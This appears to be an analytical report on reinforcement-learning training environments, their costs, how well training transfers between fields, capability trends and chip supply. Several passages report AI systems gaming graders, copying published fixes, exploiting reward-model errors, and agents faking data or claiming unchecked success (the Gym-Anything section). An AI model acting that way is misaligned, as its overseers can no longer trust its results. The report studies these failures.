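Running more attempts makes many hard tasks usable for training, but 64 attempts take eight times as much compute as 8. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If every attempt fails, the task may be too hard, or a mistake in it may make it impossible. One person suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Builders therefore have to keep making harder tasks as models improve.

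Partial credit makes more tasks usable for training. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a model on 363 office tasks. Before training, the model fully solved only 16.8% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts, but it earned some reward on 82.7% under a scheme that counted partial results and effort. The model still learns nothing from tasks on which all attempts earn the same reward. An earlier scheme that scored unfinished stretches of an attempt failed because the model learned to collect those rewards without completing the work.

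### Prices and quality control

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees, though a complex software task can occasionally cost $20,000. SemiAnalysis reports that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which it can reuse for later models. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use.

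The largest developers can afford many tasks at these prices. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, about 20 times the number of GitHub coding tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2. That amount is also small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on research computing in 2026.

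Good tasks are harder to buy. The interviewees said that finding experts is easier than supervising them and making sure they don't have a language model write the tasks. One laboratory researcher complained that many copies of websites are too buggy to be useful.

The interviewees' most consistent concern was "reward hacking", in which a model cheats the grader. For example, it may search for a published solution or look at later versions of the repository that contain the fix. If a model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and cheats successfully in another 10%, five out of six rewarded attempts are cheats, and training mostly reinforces cheating. If it solves the task honestly in 60% of attempts and still cheats in 10%, only one in seven rewarded attempts is a cheat. Loopholes therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, which are also the ones that strong models need. The interviewees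 said models had become better behaved over the previous year, but builders still had to test each grader many times.

### When practice costs more than the task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computing a developer would soon spend on each task. They work at Mechanize, which sells such tasks. They expected an average attempt to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, five times the length they were seeing at the time. At $15 per million tokens, the price of output from xAI's Grok 4, and with 64 attempts, one training run would cost

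500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task

If the developer uses the task in five runs, including research experiments, the total is $2,400.

They conclude that tasks and compute are complements, and they predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. If each task needs $2,400 of compute, a developer would spend $2,500 in total on a $100 task and $3,400 on a better $1,000 task, so the better task is worth buying if it teaches at least 36% more. If compute cost only $240, the better task would have to teach 3.6 times as much.

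The reasoning is sound, but the figure of $2,400 is uncertain. The token price is what customers pay, which is the right cost only if the developer could otherwise have sold the computing power. Erdil and colleagues took the 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek used 16 for R1-Zero, which would reduce the total to $600. A run that goes through its tasks several times would cost more. The essay also includes no measurements of how much more a model learns from an expensive task, and Mechanize benefits if developers believe the essay's conclusion.

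On the same figures, developers may soon need longer tasks more than additional ones. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that attempts were becoming about five times longer each year. If RL compute grows fourfold a year, as Josh You expected once it had caught up with pretraining, longer attempts alone would use up the extra compute. When RL compute was growing tenfold every four months, a developer would have needed about 200 times as many attempts each year, even with attempts lengthening at that rate. Longer tasks take more work to write and check, though, so quality control remains under pressure.

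### Environments that models build

Models and scripts already do much of the work of building coding tasks. SemiAnalysis describes a process called SWE-rebench, which starts with 450,000 code changes submitted on GitHub. It keeps accepted changes that come with tests and a clear description of the problem. A language model works out how to install each program, and the process confirms that some tests fail before the change and pass after it. About 5% of the changes meet these requirements, which gives 21,336 tasks.

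Another method, SWE-smith, has a model put bugs into working code. Since the original code is a solution, the model can in principle create problems it couldn't solve itself.

Developers use such methods at scale. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model, describes more than 10,000 coding environments in nine programming languages. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a project with over 45,000 environments, in which coding scores rose with the logarithm of their number. On that trend, each equal gain requires multiplying the number of environments, so low production costs matter a great deal. *Terminal-World* (2026) reports making 5,723 command-line environments with example solutions at an average cost of $0.17 each, less than a thousandth of the price of a $200 task.

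It is less clear how much models learn from these cheap tasks. In *Endless Terminals* (2026), Gandhi, Garg and colleagues generated 3,255 tasks without human help and trained three small models on them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks made by people, the largest gain was from 1.1% to 6.7%, and the other two models gained about one and two points. Training on Mehta and colleagues' 1,700 expert-built coding tasks raised a much stronger model's score from 67.4% to 82.0% on a later version of the test. The models are too different for a fair comparison of the tasks. *CodeMidas* (2026) provides better evidence for automation, because training on tasks built automatically from source code improved the much larger MiMo-V2.5 on all five outside benchmarks.

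Models also still build training environments poorly without supervision. *Gym-Anything* (2026) builds copies of ordinary applications, which often take experts weeks each. When just told to set one up, even leading agents stopped early, filled it with fake data or claimed success without checking, so the project uses a second agent to audit the first. *EnvAgent* (2026) still calls environment construction a bottleneck. Its specialised system got an average of 43.5 out of 54 repositories running, compared with 23.5 for the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code.

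Automation has most reduced the human labour needed to build training tasks in coding, where existing programs and tests supply both the problem and a way to check the answer. It can also work in other areas if software records the result. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments for everyday situations, each with a database that a grader can inspect, and reports that skills learned only in these environments transferred to three outside benchmarks. For work whose quality is a matter of judgement, a model would also have to write the grading standard, and its mistakes would become part of the training.

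### Work that nobody can repeat

Even with a perfect grader, a model needs many chances to practise, which are hard to arrange on live websites. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers this lack of practice an underrated reason for slow progress at operating websites. He accepts that a shortage of visual material in pretraining and the amount of context that video uses have also slowed progress.

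That obstacle looks temporary. Patel expects fast progress once models can build faithful copies of websites. At $20,000 each, 500 simple copies would cost only $10 million. Practice is also getting faster. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) describes a way for simulated computers to share software instead of each running a full copy, and reports up to 6.2 times as many attempts in the same time.

Building a business is a much harder case. A developer can run 64 attempts at an hour-long coding task in parallel and have the results in an hour. Sixty-four attempts at founding a company would require several years and 64 companies, each facing different customers and rivals. Success would not show which decisions mattered, because nobody can repeat those years with one decision changed. Patel sees the same problem in court cases, trading and election campaigns.

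Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 to start a company selling training data, makes a similar argument about ordinary professional work. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* quotes him saying that most work is "highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment". A record of what an expert did shows one good approach, but not whether the alternatives would have failed. Ho, whose company depends on laboratories agreeing with him, expects them to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years, 100 times the annual sum that Anthropic reportedly discussed. He also told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that progress had been fastest where results are easy to check and that other work was still stuck.

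The laboratories are betting that they won't need an environment for every kind of work, because practice on enough checkable tasks will teach general skills. Patel doubts that the skills transfer so widely. He points to a remark by Amodei that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they trained on, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. A coding experiment by Mehta and colleagues provides some evidence against his view. Their training included nothing like SWE-Marathon, a set of software projects that take models hours, but the number completed rose from one to five out of 20 after training.

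### Training in one field, testing in another

Controlled studies of small models mostly support the sceptics. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models with their pre-RL versions. Average accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields the models had practised and fell by 3.19 points in others. Because these models had been trained in different ways, Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from one area. Practice in maths helped with coding and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with law, finance or medicine. Practice on knowledge-heavy questions did carry over to maths and coding.

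*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of an 8-billion-parameter model in four simulated settings. The table shows the model's success rates after training in only one of them.

| Practice | Household | Online shop | Box puzzle | Science lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| Household | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
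| Online shop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Box puzzle | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| Science lab | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Training in one setting raised the model's success there and lowered it in all the others. Training on realistic household tasks lowered success elsewhere more than training on an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes. The losses were smaller when the training setting required more planning and gave the model more information to sort through. Adding irrelevant details to what the model saw also reduced the losses.

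These results show that training on a narrow range of tasks can make a small model less general. They are weaker evidence against the laboratories' strategy of training in thousands of environments at once. Transfer also varies a lot with the choice of fields. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested twelve pairs of fields and found improvements in nine. Measured by a statistical guarantee on accuracy, the changes ranged from a gain of 25.9 points to a loss of 4.0.

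When a model improves in a field it didn't practise, that doesn't always mean a skill has transferred. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 maths problems, and its score on the coding test HumanEval rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training the base model on chat requests instead, with a second model scoring the replies, raised the score to 82.3%. The gains were nearly the same despite such different training, so RL was probably bringing out coding ability that the base model already had.

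The same study suggests that models can make some progress on hard-to-check work, as Ho claims. On Arena-Hard, which uses another model to judge replies to open-ended requests, maths practice raised the win rate from 26.5% to 64.2%, and chat practice raised it to 79.4%. Without a strict checker, though, models can improve only as far as the scoring model is a good guide to quality. In long RL runs, they tend to exploit its errors, as DeepSeek found with R1.

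The best evidence for the laboratories' bet comes from Surge AI, a data vendor. Mehta and colleagues trained a model with 122 billion parameters on 363 office tasks that involved spreadsheets, calendars and files but no software engineering. Its score rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. It also ran formal tests in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts, up from 37.5% before the training. Careful checking is useful in many fields, so it could plausibly transfer.

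However, the model had first learned from 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and the study can't separate the effects of that distillation from those of RL. It reports a single training run with no significance test, and Surge AI sells such tasks.

Whether skills transfer may depend more on how a task is done than on its subject. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that practice at writing short scripts helped little with fixing problems in whole repositories, while writing documentation inside a repository helped more. Longer and more complex practice tasks also transferred better. This fits Mehta and colleagues' account of their coding model. Before training, its failed attempts on one benchmark typically passed 86% of the target tests, so it already had most of the knowledge it needed. In the attempts they examined, the model learned in training to follow every requirement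 and test its work more carefully.

### Skills that gain and skills that lag

The shift towards RL favours work that is easy both to check and to repeat.

| Kind of work | Checking the result | Repeating the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and much of coding | Automatic | Cheap |
| Using websites and office software | Often automatic | Cheap once someone has built a copy |
| Slides, writing and conversation | Needs human or model judgement | Cheap |
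| Running a business or an election campaign | Takes months or years | Nearly impossible |

Developers pay for training tasks in many kinds of work, which they would have little reason to do if practice in maths and coding were enough to improve everything else. They buy separate copies of Slack, Salesforce and Excel for training, and SemiAnalysis reports that doctors, lawyers and finance professionals help write the tasks in their fields. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well, and another thought demand for them might be shrinking.

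Models will likely improve more slowly at making slides and similar work than at coding, but training them for these tasks is feasible. ChinaTalk describes vendors that build training environments by combining a copy of PowerPoint with a scoring guide, often written by consultants or designers. It adds that developers may eventually do better by having a model such as GPT-6 Astra build these environments.

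AI progress is most likely to lag in business strategy, politics and other work where results come slowly and can't be repeated. RL can still help a model keep track of its goals and check its calculations in these fields. But it can't easily teach the model which strategy wins an election, because that information comes from real campaigns. For this kind of knowledge, models will depend mainly on pretraining and whatever they can learn from real use.

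## What capability trends and chip supply show so far

By late 2026, developers had been scaling RL and inference compute for about two years, and the best-known measures of capability were still rising at least as fast as before. That rules out an early slowdown, but it doesn't show whether the new inputs removed the old limit or only delayed its effects, because the measures don't account for the resources used to achieve the progress. All the new inputs also require chips, and growth in chip supply is limited too.

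### Two trends that sped up

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI built it from nearly 40 benchmarks, using a statistical model that rates the AI models and the benchmarks together. A model counts as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. The index can still separate the best models when they approach full marks on one benchmark, because it includes harder ones.

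Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Tech Jack Solutions, a secondary source, gives the rates as about 8.2 points a year before and 15.5 after. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, up from the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose by about 19 points a year over those 15 months, faster than the 15.5-point rate. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is just one data point.

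In November 2026, Epoch AI also switched to a Bayesian method for calculating the index, which gives better-justified error ranges. Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about one point on average, so the change didn't create the trend. But small gaps between models mean little. Under the old method, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 in September, three points below its November score. Under the new method, the chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 is only 72%.

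METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, shows a similar trend up to early 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, or 3.6-fold growth a year, and 89 days since 2024, or 17-fold a year. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, or eightfold growth a year.

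METR can no longer measure the strongest models well. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it has too few long ones. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress slowed in the second half of 2026. Ord expects appreciable slowing only from 2027.

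### What the timing can show

Progress sped up at roughly the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI trend. The date of the break is uncertain because the best score changes only when a model sets a record, so a handful of models determine where the two trend lines meet. Epoch AI also notes that its paper on detecting accelerations assumes a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations may be more gradual. The five-month gap is therefore weak evidence against reasoning models as the cause.

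Growth in training compute alone is a poor explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and steady growth in one input can't explain a sudden change of pace. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional ECI point takes 17% more compute. At that rate, the earlier pace of 8.2 points a year would require compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and the later pace of 15.5 points would require 11-fold growth. Fivefold growth falls between the two, so something other than compute must have improved faster after 2024, unless the benchmarks changed in a way that favoured newer models.

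Better methods are one candidate. Redwood Research expresses their effect as effective compute, the amount of raw compute that would give the same result without the improvements. Measured by loss on text, better methods had increased effective compute about threefold a year. For useful tasks such as software engineering, Redwood Research guessed in May 2025 that the gain was larger, about 4.5-fold a year, because RL and other techniques can improve results without lowering the loss. This estimate combines RL with other improvements, so it doesn't show how much RL alone contributed.

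Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data centre power in 2024 and again in 2025 and, with more efficient chips, increased its computing power about fourfold each year. Some of the extra compute went into larger RL runs, but some went into experiments that would have improved the models under any training method.

Measured progress depends on the choice of benchmarks. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis revised its index twice in a week. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 before the revisions and by 57 to 55 after the first, and both scored 53 after the second, although the models had not changed. Epoch AI's scores also vary by field. Astra scored 170 on maths but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167, so an index with more maths tests would show faster progress at OpenAI.

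Most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks, which suit RL. RL may well have caused much of the acceleration in the ECI without speeding up progress as much on other kinds of work.

Redwood Research observed that METR's trend stayed surprisingly smooth while the sources of progress shifted. It suggested that individual advances average out, as they do in other industries. That is a fair reason to expect the trend to continue through another shift, but the smoothness also makes it impossible to tell from the curve alone which inputs drove the progress.

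### Holding the cost fixed

Both sides would expect the best score to rise steadily for several years. Suppose a score rises 10 points whenever a model uses ten times as much inference compute per task. In one case, better training adds 15 points a year and compute per task stays the same. In the other, better training adds 5 points a year, and the developer gets the remaining 10 by using ten times as much compute per task as the year before.

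| Year | Best score in both cases | Cost per task, better training only | Cost per task, rising inference | Score for $1 a task, rising inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | $1 | $1 | 150 |
| 1 | 165 | $1 | $10 | 155 |
| 2 | 180 | $1 | $100 | 160 |
| 3 | 195 | $1 | $1,000 | 165 |

The best scores look the same in both cases, so a chart of them can't show which case is happening. In the second case, progress drops to 5 points a year as soon as customers refuse to pay more, but the last column shows the slower rate from the start. The ECI corresponds to the best-score column because it measures capability without adjusting for cost.

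Gundlach and colleagues did adjust for the cost of inference, and found that progress held up much better in coding and maths than on GPQA Diamond. Their data end in November 2025. More recent comparisons favour the optimists, though they come mostly from the company selling the model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. On OpenAI's own set of longer assignments, the new model scored 6.2 points higher while writing 22% fewer tokens.

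If those results are representative, OpenAI improved its best model between September and November without making each task more expensive. Two months and a few benchmarks chosen by the developer are not enough to establish a trend, and the pattern is different at other companies. TheZvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum setting but ties with its rivals at the next setting down. Part of its lead at the maximum setting evidently comes from spending more on each task. Models with equal scores can also differ greatly in cost. When GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, the average task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable.

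None of these comparisons holds training costs fixed. A developer could keep the price of each task constant by spending ever more on training. The slowdown would then come when the training budget stopped growing. The closest evidence is Redwood Research's 2025 judgement that a model trained with GPT-4's compute and the latest methods wouldn't be much worse than o3. If so, most of the progress from 2023 to 2025 didn't require more compute for the final training run. But nobody ran the experiment publicly, and developers needed more and more compute to discover those methods.

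### Tests on real work

Six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees when it tried them on its staff's work. A model can therefore set an ECI record and still fall short in work that nobody designed as a benchmark. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the result to 17 November 2026. It can't show whether progress is slowing, since there is no earlier score to compare it with. A pass mark also hides improvement below it. A model that went from doing a tenth of an assignment acceptably to doing nine-tenths could fail both times. The work of a research organisation is also a small sample of what people do.

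OpenAI has measured change over time on its own research tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents rose from March to October 2026 as follows:

| Human time the task would take | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures can be roughly compared with METR's. METR assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length. Under that assumption, and with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, OpenAI's agents would succeed half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That length doubled about every five months, which is between METR's two doubling times, but the March figure lies outside the range OpenAI measured and could easily be wrong. Naam's much slower estimate covers only June to October.

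The level is far below the 16 hours or more that METR found for Mythos Preview. Research tasks are less tidy than METR's, and success rates varied widely around the average. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models. So the gap between benchmarks and real work was wide in 2026, but results on both were improving quickly.

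OpenAI's results don't hold cost fixed either. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, up 62% from September, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. The increase in spending per researcher doesn't prove that each success became more expensive, because researchers may have given the agents more tasks, but running all those agents still required computing capacity.

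These numbers barely reflect some qualities of good work. TheZvi says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and reports mostly negative feedback from users. Astra also seemed very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one blogger's survey of opinion, but it matches what we would expect if RL improves only the qualities a grader can score.

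### One supply of chips

Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and inference can relieve a shortage of human text, but all three need chips. Anthropic's IPO filing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates how Anthropic divided $8.95 billion of computing costs in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and free access accounted for the rest.

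Rapid growth in total computing makes it easy to overlook the competition between inputs. Suppose Anthropic had 100 units of computing, divided in the same proportions as its spending, with 27 for serving customers and 73 for everything else. Tripling inference for customers would take 81 units and leave only 19 for everything else. If the total also grew fourfold, 319 units would be left, more than four times the original 73.

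Moving compute from one input to another can still bring a large gain, but that gain is limited. Suppose a developer's score rises 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute and 10 for each tenfold increase in inference compute. If it spends 99% of a fixed budget on training, shifting to the best split, 60% training and 40% inference, adds about 13 points, nearly a year's progress on the recent ECI trend. At that split, an extra unit of compute is equally useful for training or inference, so shifting more in either direction lowers the score. Further progress then requires better methods or more chips.

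AI labs probably differ in how much of their compute goes to inference. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went to inference, and he believes the share is now near half or higher. The share Anthropic used to serve customers fell while demand exceeded the compute it could get. Its research budget also includes a lot of inference, for internal use of Claude and for the attempts models make during RL training.

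### Inference capacity and arithmetic capacity

The shift towards inference has been easier because newer chips suit it. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all the AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Their conventional compute capacity, which is the total number of simple 8-bit calculations they can perform per second at peak, grew 2.6-fold. The estimated number of requests from AI agents that they could serve at once grew 4.6-fold.

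Agents often work with a very long context, such as a code repository and a record of their work so far. To write each new token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and the stored context from memory, which may leave the arithmetic units idle. Memory size, memory speed and the links between chips can therefore matter more than peak arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, describes Li's test load, in which each request has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. On this load, an Nvidia GB300 chip has eight times the capacity of the older H200, a much larger advantage than it has in peak arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, supplies 73% of the world's agentic inference capacity but only 50% of its peak compute.

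The 4.6-fold figure has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, which covers uncertainty about how many chips companies sold. The figure also relies on predicted throughput, and when Epoch AI checked this with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted amount. This shortfall matters little for the growth rate if older chips fall short by the same proportion, but better or worse software on the newer chips would change the rate.

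Developers can therefore use the same chips for much more agent work and many more RL attempts on long tasks than growth in FLOP would suggest. Pretraining benefits less because it processes many tokens together and makes fuller use of the arithmetic units. Synthetic text may also benefit less than agents do, because rewriting short documents is unlike the workload tested. The limit on compute has thus eased most for the inputs that developers have been turning to.

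The total capacity of chips to run AI agents will probably grow more slowly from here. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier. If each year's additions keep growing at that rate, total capacity will grow about 3.6-fold in the next year, down from 4.6-fold, and annual growth will then fall towards 3.3-fold. Nvidia's next generation of chips may not sustain even that, since Epoch AI expects the VR200 to have only about 2.2 times the inference capacity of the GB300. Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, particularly for long-context agent work.

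Growth in the new supply of conventional compute has already slowed from its peak. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Some of the data show signs of further slowing, but Bogaart and colleagues say this isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

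A leading laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world supply for a while if the laboratory takes a larger share of it. If a laboratory held a tenth of the world's compute and its compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.6-fold, it would hold all of it in just over five years. Its growth would have to slow well before then, because other laboratories and other uses need chips too.

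### If spending growth slows

AI companies have gained computing power mostly by spending more. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of that year.

Compute can grow faster or slower than spending, depending on prices. Redwood Research estimates that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year, so fourfold growth in spending over a year would normally buy 5.4 times as much compute. But Dwarkesh Patel reports that short-term rental prices had risen over 40% since February 2026, and that Google was paying SpaceX about twice the short-term rate for a large, secure supply. If prices rose 40% in a year, fourfold growth in spending would buy only 2.9 times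 as much compute.

Revenue has to keep up as well. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew about 45% in the third quarter, a third of the rate in the second. Four quarters of 45% growth would multiply revenue by 4.4, just enough to match its spending on compute. If growth slowed further, Anthropic would have to borrow more, raise more from investors or buy fewer chips.

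Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's contracts support this for the next few years, since Tom's Hardware estimates that the company has committed to about $800 billion of further computing. But such a large commitment is dangerous if the forecast behind it is wrong. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* (2026), Amodei gives the example of a company that buys $1 trillion of compute, earns only $800 billion and goes bankrupt. He thinks a company could also go bankrupt if it misjudged the arrival of very capable AI by one year. A cautious developer would therefore slow its purchases before investors forced it to.

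In 2025, Redwood Research expected training compute to grow 3.5-fold a year and better methods to multiply that by 4.5, for about 16-fold annual growth in effective compute. To give a rough idea of the effect on capabilities, the table assumes that this pace corresponds to 15 ECI points a year and that the score rises with the logarithm of effective compute.

| What changes | Growth in training compute | Gain from methods | ECI points a year |
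|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5× | 4.5× | 15 |
| Spending grows by half each year | 2× | 4.5× | 12 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.35× | 4.5× | 10 |
| Spending stops growing and methods improve half as fast | 1.35× | 2.1× | 6 |

If the pause lasts, the last row is more realistic than the third, because progress in algorithms has depended on growth in compute, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. The new inputs do not remove that dependence, since a developer with a flat budget can do more RL only by doing less of something else.

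AI systems that improve AI could make up for some of the growth lost to a slowdown in spending but, on Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, not yet all of it. They tentatively calculate that each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents launched, and think it has been increasing lately.

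Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would slow two or three years after compute growth did, and in 2025 it expected compute growth to slow by around 2029. If developers slowed their compute growth in 2027 instead, the capability trend might still show no slowdown in 2028.
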